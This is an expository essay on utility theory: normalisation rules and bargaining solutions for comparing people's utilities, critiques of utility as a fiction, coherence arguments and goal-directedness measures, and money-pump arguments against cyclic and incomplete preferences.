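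The AI researcher Abram Demski discusses this problem in an essay that Habryka (2020) excerpts in *Comparing Utilities*. He thinks the best strategy is to report 1 for every option above a chosen threshold and 0 for every option below it. The rule then becomes approval voting, in which people mark the options they find acceptable. Agents that can't lie but can change their own preferences have an incentive to actually acquire these extreme ones.

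### Scales with the same spread

Sen objected in 1970 that there is no special reason to consider a scale from 0 to 1 fair. We could equally well assign 0 to each person's worst option and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. Ann's utilities would then be about 0.95, 0.05, 0 and 0, and Ben's would be 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A would score 0.95 and B 0.55, so this rule selects A, the opera.

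Sen took this to show that the choice of scale is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree. They think a good scale should give everyone equal say over the result, and that some scales do this better than others. They reject Sen's alternative because it favours people who have a few excellent options over people who have a few terrible ones. They reject range normalisation because it gives too much influence to people like Ben, who put every option into one of two clusters, and too little to people like Ann, who have a rare favourite.

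Their most striking example is about moral theories. Sophie is 99% sure of a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If each theory's values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Even her 1% doubt then means she must tell the murderer the truth.

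They propose variance normalisation, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Taking an average over options requires a probability for each option. If all four holidays are equally likely, the figures are:

- Ann: the mean is (1 + 0.05)/4 = 0.2625, the variance is about 0.182 and the standard deviation is about 0.426.
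- Ben: the mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

We then divide each person's utilities by that person's standard deviation, which makes both variances 1.

| Option | Ann, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.35 | 0 | 2.35 |
| B | 0.12 | 2 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This rule picks A. It stretches Ann's utilities more than Ben's because three of her four options are almost equally good to her.

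Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a geometrical argument for using the variance, which treats a person's four utilities as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Someone who gives all four options the same number has no influence on the result, so we can measure a person's influence by the distance from their point to the nearest point with four equal coordinates. For Ann, that nearest point has 0.2625 for every option and is about 0.85 away, while Ben's is 1 away. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, it is always proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

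The argument depends on how we measure distance. If only the largest difference counts, equal distance leads back to range normalisation. If we add up all the differences without squaring them, the rule instead equalises the average distance from the median. The paper admits that geometry doesn't settle the choice between these rules. But it also argues that a small increase in anyone's weight should improve the expected result, measured in that person's own rescaled utilities, by the same amount for everyone. This again leads to equalising variance, which the paper tentatively concludes is the best rule of its kind.

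The probabilities are a more serious difficulty. If we leave out D and treat the other three holidays as equally likely, A scores 2.17 and B scores 2.23, so the choice switches to B. Ann and Ben would have to agree on how likely staying at home is before deciding where to go, even though both have better options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the probabilities an agent would assign, before seeing any evidence, to facing each set of options. These stay the same from one decision to the next, but they are hard to discover, and two people may have different ones. They reply that adding up different people's utilities requires shared probabilities anyway, for the reasons Mongin's theorem gives.

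Under variance normalisation, nobody gains by lying if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Demski points out that the rule penalises people who push all their reports to 0 or 1, because doing so raises their variance. But if Ben realises that C is not going to win, he can report 0, 1, 0, 0, which lowers his standard deviation to 0.43 and makes B worth 2.31 to him after rescaling. B now scores 2.43 against 2.35 for A, so Ben gets his hike. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned Demski that in practice people's beliefs about elections differ a lot, and that this rule encourages particularly bad kinds of strategic voting. Afterwards, Demski thought range normalisation was probably the better rule.

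### Bargaining without a common unit

The mathematician John Nash suggested a different approach in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. For Ann and Ben this is D. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome x that maximises the product of their gains:

(u_Ann(x) − u_Ann(D)) × (u_Ben(x) − u_Ben(D))

If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Adding a constant to her utilities changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The rule therefore needs no common unit and no probabilities over options.

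Let p be the chance of A in a lottery between A and B. (C and D have no place in the lottery, because B is at least as good for both Ann and Ben.) Ann's expected utility is 0.05 + 0.95p and Ben's is 1 − p, and both of them get 0 from D, so the product is

(0.05 + 0.95p)(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p − 0.95p²

This product is largest when p = 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Ann's expected utility is then 0.5 and Ben's is 0.526, so the product is 0.263, compared with 0.05 for B alone and 0 for A alone.

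Nash derived the product from four conditions. The solution must not depend on the scales of the utilities, and it must leave no way to make one person better off without making the other worse off. It must also treat the bargainers alike if their positions are alike, and stay the same if options they didn't choose become unavailable. To see how these conditions lead to the 47% lottery, multiply Ann's utilities by 2 and Ben's by 1.9, which the first condition lets us do. A is now worth 2 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and B is worth 0.1 to Ann and 1.9 to Ben, so each option totals 2. The lottery is worth 1 to each of them.

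Suppose Ann and Ben could divide up to 2 of these units however they liked. Their positions would be alike, so they would take 1 each. If we then remove every division that the holidays can't provide, the lottery still provides 1 each, so that division must remain the solution.

The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes Nash's rule as a collective normalisation, because each person's scale depends on what everyone else wants. On these scales A and B have the same total, so a group that only added up utilities would rank A, B and any lottery between them equally. Nash's rule selects only the lottery that gives each person a gain of 1.

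Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. Each bargainer should get the same fraction of the largest gain that person could hope for, given that the other person won't accept anything worse than disagreement. The most that either Ann or Ben could hope for is 1, so their expected utilities have to be equal:

0.05 + 0.95p = 1 − p

This gives p = 0.95/1.95, or about 49%. The four rules have now produced four different answers:

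| Rule | Choice | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | B | 0.05 | 1 |
| Variance, equal probabilities | A | 1 | 0 |
| Nash | 47% A, 53% B | 0.5 | 0.526 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 49% A, 51% B | 0.513 | 0.513 |

The two bargaining rules can differ by much more than this. Suppose Ann and Ben may use only lotteries that give A at most a 50% chance. Both rules' previous solutions are still available, and Nash's stays at 47%. But Ann's highest possible utility is now 0.525, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule requires (0.05 + 0.95p)/0.525 = 1 − p, which reduces the chance of A to about 32%. People who think unchosen options should make no difference will see this as a mistake, but it may seem reasonable to those who think a fair share depends on what each person could have had.

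*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* objects to both solutions because they are incompatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for the group. A group that follows Nash's rule prefers the 47% lottery to both A and B. But a lottery between A and B can't have a higher expected utility than both of them, so no utility function can represent the group's preferences. If the lottery picks A, Nash's rule would favour holding the lottery again, and Ann could fairly complain that she had already won.

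The paper's own proposal for bargaining is the menu version of relative utilitarianism, restricted to options that both people like at least as much as disagreement. It satisfies the axioms, but here it picks B and leaves Ann with 0.05. If she and Ben care about giving each other a fair chance, they may reasonably prefer a rule that violates the independence axiom.

Bargaining rules also reward people who have less to lose from disagreement. Suppose that if they don't agree, Ben can go hiking, which is worth 0.5 to him, while Ann stays at home. Ben's gain from the lottery is then 0.5 − p. The chance of A falls from 47% to 22% under Nash's solution, and from 49% to 24% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. This may be a good prediction of what two self-interested people would agree to. But Ann enjoys the opera just as much as before, so the change reflects Ben's stronger bargaining position and isn't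 evidence about whose gain is larger.

Ann can still gain a little by lying. If she claims not to care about the lake, both solutions become an even chance of A or B, and her true expected utility rises to 0.525. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any rule that rescales utilities, respects unanimity and has no dictator gives somebody a reason to lie in some cases.

### A unit outside the agents

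Caradonna and Raines return to the "outside thing" that Luce and Raiffa thought was missing. They look for a family of changes to the world that could serve as a measuring rod for everyone. Let φₜ(x) be the state of the world we get by starting with x and adding an amount t of something. Adding nothing must leave x as it was, and adding one amount and then another must be the same as adding both at once. This something is a unit for a utility function u if

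u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every amount t that it is possible to add. If a single family of changes satisfies this equation for everyone's utility function, Caradonna and Raines say that the utilities are interpersonally comparable.

In their simplest example, each person's utility is the amount of one good plus a function of a second good, and that function can differ between people. Suppose Ann and Ben share a house with h hours of heating a day and a garden of size g. Ann's utility is h + √g and Ben's is h + 3√g. An extra hour of heating adds 1 to both utilities, whatever the size of the garden, so heating can be their common unit. They could move to a house with a garden of size 9 instead of 4, but they would lose 1.8 hours of heating a day. The larger garden would add 1 to Ann's utility and 3 to Ben's. The lost heating would subtract 1.8 from each, so Ann would lose 0.8,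 Ben would gain 1.2, and their total utility would rise by 0.4.

They prove that a planner must add up these utilities if she compares only people's gains and losses, treats everyone alike and otherwise keeps to versions of Arrow's conditions. A common unit, when one exists, therefore offers a way around Arrow's theorem.

But there can be more than one common unit. A change to the garden that adds t to √g adds t to Ann's utility and 3t to Ben's, so dividing Ben's utilities by 3 makes the garden a common unit too. This rescaling doesn't alter anyone's preferences, but it reverses the decision about the house.

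| Common unit | Ann's change | Ben's change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | −0.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Garden | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The same freedom explains how several rules for combining utilities are related. For lotteries over the four holidays, the common unit can be a shift of probability from D to another option or mixture of options. Such a shift raises each person's expected utility at a constant rate. Dividing each person's utilities by that person's rate puts them in the common unit, and adding them up gives a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem.

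The weights depend on which shift we use. Moving probability from D to B raises Ann's expected utility at a rate of 0.05 and Ben's at a rate of 1. To equalize these rates, we multiply Ann's utilities by 20, and A then beats B by 20 to 2. Moving probability from D to a coin toss between A and B raises Ann's expected utility at a rate of 0.525 and Ben's at 0.5. If we equalize those rates instead, B beats A by 2.10 to 1.90. Caradonna and Raines obtain relative utilitarianism by moving probability from the worst prize to the best, when everyone agrees which prizes those are. Ann and Ben disagree about the best holiday, but moving probability from D to the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gives the same weights, because it raises both their utilities at the same rate.

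Nash's product comes from a different kind of change, which multiplies the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same factor. For example, Ann and Ben could double their chance of each holiday and lower their chance of staying at home to match. This doubles both their expected utilities, so it adds the same amount, about 0.69, to the natural logarithm of each. The logarithms therefore have a common unit, and adding them ranks lotteries in the same order as multiplying the utilities. Economists call this product the Nash social welfare function. It agrees with Nash's bargaining solution here because D is both the worst outcome and the disagreement point.

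Harsanyi's weighted sums, relative utilitarianism and Nash's product are therefore all sums of comparable utilities that differ only in the unit. Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, the only methods of this kind are these three and combinations of them. This greatly narrows the formulas a planner can defend as adding up amounts of the same thing. But they say that choosing between the remaining units takes further economic or moral reasons, and Ann and Ben need such reasons to decide between the opera and the lake.

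They also show that some familiar ways of adding up people's gains have no common unit. In one example, three households have different tastes and incomes, and a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. Economists often measure a household's loss from a tax by the amount of money it would have to lose, at some fixed prices, to be equally badly off. By this measure, the households lose a total of 1.55 under the tax on the first good and 1.31 under the tax on the second, so the second tax looks better. But no family of changes adds the same amount to all three households' money measures.

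If the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the losses are 0.65 and 0.88, and the first tax looks better. The richest of the three households spends most of its income on the first good. The money measure gives that household's losses more weight, while the percentage measure counts a 1% loss equally for rich and poor. A planner who thinks a 1% loss matters more to a poor household would need another unit.

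Everyone has to count more of a common unit as an improvement, so no such unit exists if, in some state of the world, no possible change would be better for everyone. For example, if Ann and Ben are dividing a cake and each wants only as much of it as possible, any change that helps one of them hurts the other. This is a serious restriction, since people often want to compare utilities in such conflicts.

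Even where a common unit exists, Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat people's utilities as amounts of the same thing. An hour of heating is the same length for Ann and Ben, but Ben may feel the cold far more than Ann and enjoy the garden more by the same factor. Measuring their utilities in hours of heating would then hide the difference in how strongly they feel, which is the difference that worried Jevons.

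## Does the rationalist critique show that utility is a fiction?

An hour of heating is a real quantity that Ann and Ben can both measure, but nobody has found a comparable unit of utility. *A Critique of “Utility”* (2025), an essay on the blog The Wayward Axolotl, argues that people who talk about utility tend to forget this and think of value as a substance, as if a house contained a certain amount of it. People can measure a substance, trade it, and add up how much everyone has. The blogger thinks they can do none of this with value, and calls utility "a convenient fiction". When someone else linked to the essay on LessWrong, several commenters replied that it attacked the wrong idea of utility.

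### Five things utility might be

The essay considers five meanings for the utility of a thing to a person:

- Reproductive: how much it adds to her reproductive fitness.
- Desire-based: how much she values it psychologically.
- Hedonic: how much it adds to her pleasure, minus her pain.
- Energetic: how much work she would do for it.
- Monetary: how much money she would pay for it.

In each case, the blogger looks for a number that applies to one person, then for a way to add those numbers up across a society.

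Biologists can count offspring, but a person's children may all die young. Counting only children who reach adulthood ignores whether they go on to have children, and counting grandchildren leaves the same problem one generation later. All of these counts take decades, and none shows how much a single action contributed. For a whole society, we could use population size, but a population can't grow forever, and once it stops growing, one family can grow only if others shrink.

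Desire seems closer to what people mean by utility, because it moves them to act. The blogger distinguishes between hunger (only an urge), the learned knowledge that hamburgers are good food, and the desire for a hamburger now. Only the desire gives a value to a particular outcome, and it doesn't last. Someone who wants a house stops wanting one once she has bought it, though the house presumably still matters to her. People hardly ever desire air unless they are under water. The blogger concludes that the brain produces desires in response to situations, and that no part of it assigns a number to every possible state of the world. These desires have no common scale on which we could add one person's to another's.

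Pleasure and pain are also hard to measure, since other people can only infer them. Even with a perfect measuring device, we couldn't work out the total effect of moving from Toronto to Vancouver without knowing how life in Toronto would have gone. The blogger also believes that pleasure and pain always balance out in the long run, so nothing anyone does changes the total. That claim is much more doubtful, and most of the essay's argument leaves it out. What makes one person happier also may not work for everyone. High status may please whoever has it, but a society can't give high status to all its members.

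Work has the advantage of being physical, but people differ in how much of it they can do, and one person may know an easier way to get the same thing. People also work no more than they have to, so we rarely see the most they are willing to do. Even that maximum depends on the alternatives. Someone who can get a tuna sandwich for an hour's work won't work much longer than that for a hamburger.

The remaining candidate is money, which people do add up. But a price can't measure what a good is worth to both the buyer and the seller, because they trade only when the buyer values the good more than the money and the seller values it less. Market prices also depend on how much money people have, so a rich person's desires affect them more than a poor person's.

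### Speedometers and gas pedals

The blogger explains many of these failures by distinguishing measurement from control. A speedometer measures a car's speed. The gas pedal changes the speed but doesn't measure it, and the same pedal position can send different amounts of fuel into different engines. Desires and prices are like gas pedals. A desire makes a person act, and a higher price makes sellers produce more and buyers buy less, but neither measures how much value a thing contains.

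This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that value exists in objects and that our desires detect it. It doesn't show that desires can't be measured. A mechanic can measure how far down a pedal is, even though the pedal isn't a measuring instrument. Similarly, we could use Ana's choices between tea and gambles on coffee to find out how her preferences are arranged, without assuming that they detect anything in the drinks. The pedals better illustrate the problem of comparing people, because knowing that two drivers both have the pedal halfway down doesn't tell us which engine is getting more fuel.

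In the essay's most detailed example, a man takes home $3,000 a month and spends $1,500 on rent and utilities, $500 on food, $500 on entertainment and $500 on everything else. If spending measured value, he would value food and entertainment equally. But when his employer cuts his salary by $500 a month, he keeps spending $500 on food and gives up entertainment, so he must have valued food more all along.

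The example shows that spending is a poor measure of value, but one unchanging utility function can represent the man both before and after the cut. Suppose each dollar he spends on food adds 3 to his utility until he has spent $500, and only 0.5 after that, while each dollar he spends on entertainment adds 1. Before the cut, he has $1,000 left after paying for rent and everything else. He does best to spend $500 on food and $500 on entertainment, which gives him 1,500 from food and 500 from entertainment. When the cut leaves him only $500, he does best to spend it all on food. He spent equal amounts on food and entertainment before the cut, although food was worth more to him, because spending depends on what the next dollar will add, as the blogger recognises, and not on the total.

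The figure of 3 is arbitrary. Any number above 1 would lead to the same two budgets, so we can't tell from his spending how much more he values food. We could learn more by offering him gambles, as we did with Ana. One LessWrong commenter found it telling that the essay never mentions risk, because attitudes to risk are the obvious reason for economists to distinguish utility from money.

### Which objections survive?

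One LessWrong commenter replied that the blogger seemed unaware of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which doesn't assume that value is a substance. On this view, a critic of utility should say which axiom is wrong and why. Another commenter pointed out that voltage and entropy are properties of systems rather than substances, and nobody calls them fictional for that reason. A third thought "convenient fiction" was just a hostile name for a model.

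One commenter also objected that nobody seems to hold the five definitions. Another pointed out that this isn't quite fair. Philosophers often discuss hedonic and desire-based theories, and economists often treat money as utility to simplify calculations.

If utility means only a set of numbers that represents an agent's choices, the objections to reproductive, hedonic and energetic utility don't apply. Ana's 0.8 for tea isn't meant to measure her fitness, her pleasure or her willingness to work. The objections to money don't apply either, though they are still good objections to treating a country's GDP as its total utility.

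The objections to desire-based utility are harder to dismiss. If the brain produces desires only when a situation calls for them, a person may have no preference between many pairs of outcomes, which violates the completeness axiom. The blogger doesn't put it this way, but this would answer the demand to name an axiom. It would also count against the claim, made by the commenter who compared utility to voltage, that a person's utility function contains everything she cares about, because the theorem gives her such a function only if her preferences satisfy the axioms. LessWrong's own reference entry, *Utility Functions*, says that human drives aren't consistent enough for this, though it allows that utility functions can be useful for modelling people in groups, as economists do.

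The essay's claim that we can't simply add up different people's utilities also holds, because one person's VNM function has no unit in common with another's. Robbins made a similar argument in 1932, and the replies to him apply here too. The example of status adds little, because if we had a common unit, a sum of utilities would include any unhappiness that one person's promotion caused her colleagues.

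So someone who uses utility only to represent preferences need not worry that it is a fiction. If an agent satisfies the axioms, the utility function does represent her preferences, though for most people it is at best an approximation.

### Can any behaviour be explained this way?

The blogger also argued that desires depend on context, since someone who has just eaten a hamburger no longer wants one. A defender of utility can easily answer that eating a hamburger when hungry and eating one when full are different outcomes with different utilities. But if we can always redescribe the outcomes after seeing what someone chose, no choice can count against the theory. One LessWrong commenter who used "utility" for whatever drives a person's decisions admitted that this was "kind of a circular" definition that didn't carry much information.

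Eli Tyre raised this problem in a LessWrong post in 2021. He had assumed that any rational agent must have a utility function, because someone could otherwise exploit it with a money pump. But he then imagined a hungry person who pays for an excellent meal, then gladly pays to be hungry again so that he can enjoy another one. The person seems to prefer being full to being hungry and being hungry to being full. Someone could take his money indefinitely, but he is getting a service he wants.

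A commenter replied that the diner really values the pleasure of eating, and wanting more of that isn't cyclical. Tyre had already considered a similar move, assigning utilities to changes between states instead of to the states themselves. He saw no reason why an agent couldn't also want to rotate between different changes. We could then redescribe the outcomes again, and we would always find some utility function eventually. But he asked why we should look for one if the threat of exploitation no longer persuades us that an agent needs it.

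The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had made the general point in 2018, using a construction that others had published before him. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. For any agent whatsoever, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then gets 1 at every moment, and it would have got less by behaving in any other way. A robot that does nothing but twitch is therefore maximising utility perfectly. (A commenter noted that the construction needs a small repair if some other action would let the agent last longer and collect more 1s. We can make U stay at 0 forever after the first departure from what the agent would do.)

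Even an apparently clear cycle can disappear this way. Suppose Ana chooses coffee over tea on Monday, tea over water on Tuesday, and water over coffee on Wednesday. Her choices are consistent if tea on Monday and tea on Tuesday are different outcomes.

Earlier, we used Ana's utility of 0.8 for tea to predict that she would choose an even chance of coffee or water over a 60% chance of tea. We could test this because we had decided in advance that there were only three outcomes. If she had chosen the tea gamble, we would have had to conclude that she had changed her mind, made a mistake or violated an axiom. If we could have added a fourth outcome afterwards, such as "coffee that she nearly missed", her choice could not have tested the prediction. The theory is therefore testable only if we fix a description of the outcomes before we see the choices, and the theorem doesn't supply that description.

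Shah concluded that theorems about consistent preferences don't show that an intelligent system must pursue goals, because a twitching robot meets their conditions too. Katja Grace disagreed in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). She accepted that some utility function fits any behaviour, but argued that the pressure to be consistent still pushes agents towards having goals.

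### Simple functions and measurable goals

One commenter on Tyre's post proposed that we consider only simple utility functions. Suppose a woman drives to work by a different route whenever a road is closed. We could list what she does for every combination of closures, but it is much shorter to say that she wants to arrive quickly, and we can also use this to predict what she will do when a new road closes. For the twitching robot, Shah's function is no shorter than a complete list of the robot's movements, so we can't use it to predict anything that isn't already on the list.

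This also suggests that the purpose of a utility function is to summarize an agent's preferences. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs to compare, but if the agent's preferences are transitive, one ranked list can replace the 45 comparisons. If her preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe her preferences between infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. This summary is useful even if nothing in her head corresponds to the numbers.

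Another commenter in the thread answered that we already explain people by their goals and beliefs, and that utility theory can make these explanations worse. Someone who always keeps her promises follows a simple rule, but a utility function that captures the rule may be very complicated. The commenter who had proposed simple functions agreed that many agents are easier to describe by their rules, and recommended using both kinds of description, but had no proof that capable agents will tend to have simple utility functions. It seems right to treat that claim as unproven, because it is about what agents are actually like and could turn out to be false.

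Tyre suggested replacing utility functions with something like a slope. In each situation, an agent prefers to move in some directions and not in others, and these directions can change as it moves. This describes the diner well. But a commenter pointed out that it has the same fault as utility, since we can explain any behaviour by saying that the slope pointed towards whatever the agent did next.

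MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea that utility should predict behaviour into a formula. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor and sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. It then moves one way or the other. Give the mouse a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that pursues the cheese with reliability β moves towards it with probability

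p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The mouse moves at random if β is 0 and almost always gets the cheese if β is very large. Its goal-directedness score is the average log probability of its actual moves under the best-fitting β, minus the average log probability of those moves under a coin toss.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which makes p equal to 0.8. The score is then

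(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two moves. Doubling the utilities halves the best β but doesn't change the score, which is correct because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident.

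The table adds a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is. The last column shows the best score a mouse can get if we choose its utility function afterwards, where that function can be any function of the cheese's location and the mouse's direction.

| The mouse | Score if the goal is cheese | Best score for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
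| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

If the goal is cheese, the mouse that always goes left looks no more purposeful than one that tosses a coin. If we allow any goal, it looks as purposeful as possible, because we can give it a utility function that values going left. The formula therefore has the same limitation as the theorem. We can use it to judge whether a goal explains a mouse's behaviour only if we have some other reason to take that goal seriously.

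*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a related method from Orseau and colleagues (2018) that calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". That method also draws on Dennett and on the idea that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. This supports the claim that utility is a fiction less than it seems to, because although an observer chooses which goals to test, anyone who tests the left-going mouse for an interest in cheese will get a score of 0.

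### What to use for people instead

LessWrong writers had doubted that utility functions describe people long before the 2025 essay. Sotala (2010), in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, accepted that some enormously complex utility function could in principle model anyone's preferences. He objected that many other models could too, and that this one gives people the wrong intuitions. He thought utility functions were suitable for designing an AI, which we want to be predictable and to have stable preferences, but not for describing humans, who lack both qualities.

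He suggested decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend had published in 1993. It begins with ordinary expected utility and relaxes it in stages. Suppose option A pays 200 if one event happens and −200 if another does, while option B pays −500 if the first happens and 500 if the second does. If the first event has a 60% chance and the second has a 40% chance, A's expected utility is 40 and B's is −100, so A is better by 140.

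In the next stage, a person's attention wanders between the two events, so the weight she gives the first one changes from moment to moment. If the weight drops to 0.4, B looks better by 140. She adds up these differences until the total in favour of one option reaches a threshold. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The running total in favour of A is then −140, 140, 280 and 420. With a threshold of 300, she chooses A after the fourth thought. If she is in a hurry and her threshold is only 100, she chooses B after the first.

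Later stages let her start with a bias from past experience, which makes her more likely to stick with what she knows when she is in a hurry. They also let early and late impressions count differently, and they give consequences more weight as she gets closer to committing, with bad consequences gaining weight faster than good ones. The final stage accounts for how long each thought takes. Expected utility is the special case without any of these effects.

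The theory describes how long people deliberate and why they waver, which expected utility leaves out. But the payoffs of 200 and −500 are still utilities, so the theory changes what people do with the numbers without getting rid of them. Sotala noticed that it also keeps each payoff fixed over time, which he thought was false of people. He had first come across the theory two days earlier and didn't vouch for it.

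A commenter replied that a model is only worth having if it predicts better than its rivals, and that economists predict a good deal by assuming people are roughly rational. They predict, for example, that people buy less of something when its price goes up, and that a legal limit on rents causes a shortage of homes. Another commenter thought the first prediction was trivial. Sotala conceded that utility functions can be a useful simplification in some situations, and said he should have mentioned this in his post. He still opposed using them everywhere.

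In 2014, Qiaochu Yuan objected specifically to LessWrong's members talking about utility functions when discussing how people ought to live. He considered the idea an occasionally useful metaphor that people sometimes took too seriously. Some thought they knew their own utility function and said bizarre things about what it required of them, and he worried that others might act on such conclusions. He also thought the theorem depended on assumptions that never hold in practice, such as an agent knowing every probability exactly and being able to calculate its utilities in time to use them.

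Yuan didn't offer a replacement, and a commenter asked him for one. Another suggested keeping "utility function" for computer programs and using words like "good" and "better" for people. A third objected that without utility functions we couldn't say what ideally rational choice would be, but agreed with much of Yuan's complaint because having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational. A person who consistently maximises the wrong function may do more harm than one who has never tried to write hers down. The commenter thought people shouldn't act as if they had the right function until they know how to find it.

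## Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

Even if real people don't have utility functions, perhaps they would choose better if they did. The usual argument is that an agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will sometimes give up things it wants and get nothing in return. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), starting with cases that involve no chance.

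### Consistent prices

Robert, a hospital administrator, has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. If Robert paid for the transplant and turned down ten such machines, he would save one life with money that could have saved 30. He can avoid such waste only by choosing as if a life had a single price. For example, he might buy everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and nothing that costs more. (Projects too big for his budget complicate this slightly.) He doesn't need a price in mind, and several prices may fit his choices.

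The same goes for an agent who wants more than one thing. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. No single exchange rate between apples and oranges could justify all three trades.

Yudkowsky claims that a large family of theorems supports a similar conclusion about uncertain choices. He says that an agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would serve it better. He admits in a footnote that his own examples aren't theorems. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that there are no theorems of this kind. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, describes agents that satisfy its axioms but doesn't show that other agents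 lose anything. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. But Wald's theorem starts with a number for how bad each result would be, so it assumes much of what we want to prove. Anyone who thinks that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off therefore has to show this for each axiom.

### Paying for a cup of coffee twice

Gustafsson (2022) attempts this in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A money-pump argument is meant to show that, in some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent who violates an axiom would pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which offers were coming.

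Ruth can have her coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (cups A, B and C). She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. Her preferences therefore form a cycle: A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

Suppose Ruth has cup A. Someone offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and finally B for A−, which is a cup with one lump and a charge of one cent. If Ruth prefers A to B, she should still prefer it at some small charge, and we can suppose that one cent is small enough. She accepts all three trades and ends up with the kind of cup she started with and one cent less.

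This pump works only if Ruth doesn't look ahead. If she knows about all three offers, she can reason backwards from the last one. At the third offer she would trade B for A−, so accepting B at the second would lead to A−. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between C and A, so she takes C, keeps it and loses nothing.

Gustafsson gets around this by putting the charge first. Ruth again has cup A, and she knows that she will get up to three offers:

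| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | She gets A−, and the offers end | She gets the second offer |
| Second | She gets B, and the offers end | She gets the third offer |
| Third | She gets C | She keeps A |

At the third offer she would choose C over A, so refusing the second offer would lead to C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B at the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, and she prefers A− to B. So she pays the cent, although she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

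This pump avoids the usual weakness of backward reasoning, which assumes that Ruth would still trust herself to choose rationally after making a mistake. If she reached the third offer without making a mistake, she would choose C there, which would make refusing B a mistake. So she can't reach the third offer without making one. Likewise, if she reached the second offer without making a mistake, she would take B there, which would make refusing A− a mistake. So the only way to avoid a mistake is to pay at the first offer. A longer series of offers can make her pay more than $1,000,000, as long as small charges never change how she ranks the cups.

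Paying is Ruth's best option given what she would do later, so Gustafsson blames her preferences rather than her choice. She might answer that she prefers B to "A− when I could have kept A", though she never otherwise prefers B to A. But if we accept every redescription like this, no series of choices can be irrational, as we saw with Shah's twitching robot. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. This rules out Ruth's excuse if the missed opportunity isn't worth caring about. But someone has to judge which differences are worth caring about, because the axioms don't specify them.

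### When neither option is better

An agent can violate completeness without having cyclic preferences. Suppose Grace has a place at a music school with a $10,000 grant (A) and could have a place at a law school instead (B). She doesn't prefer either one. Let A− be the music school with a $9,900 grant. She prefers A to A−, but she can't rank A− against B either.

This shows that Grace isn't indifferent between A and B. If she were, B would be exactly as good as A, and so better than A−. Someone who is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one is slightly improved, but an extra $100 doesn't help Grace decide between music and law.

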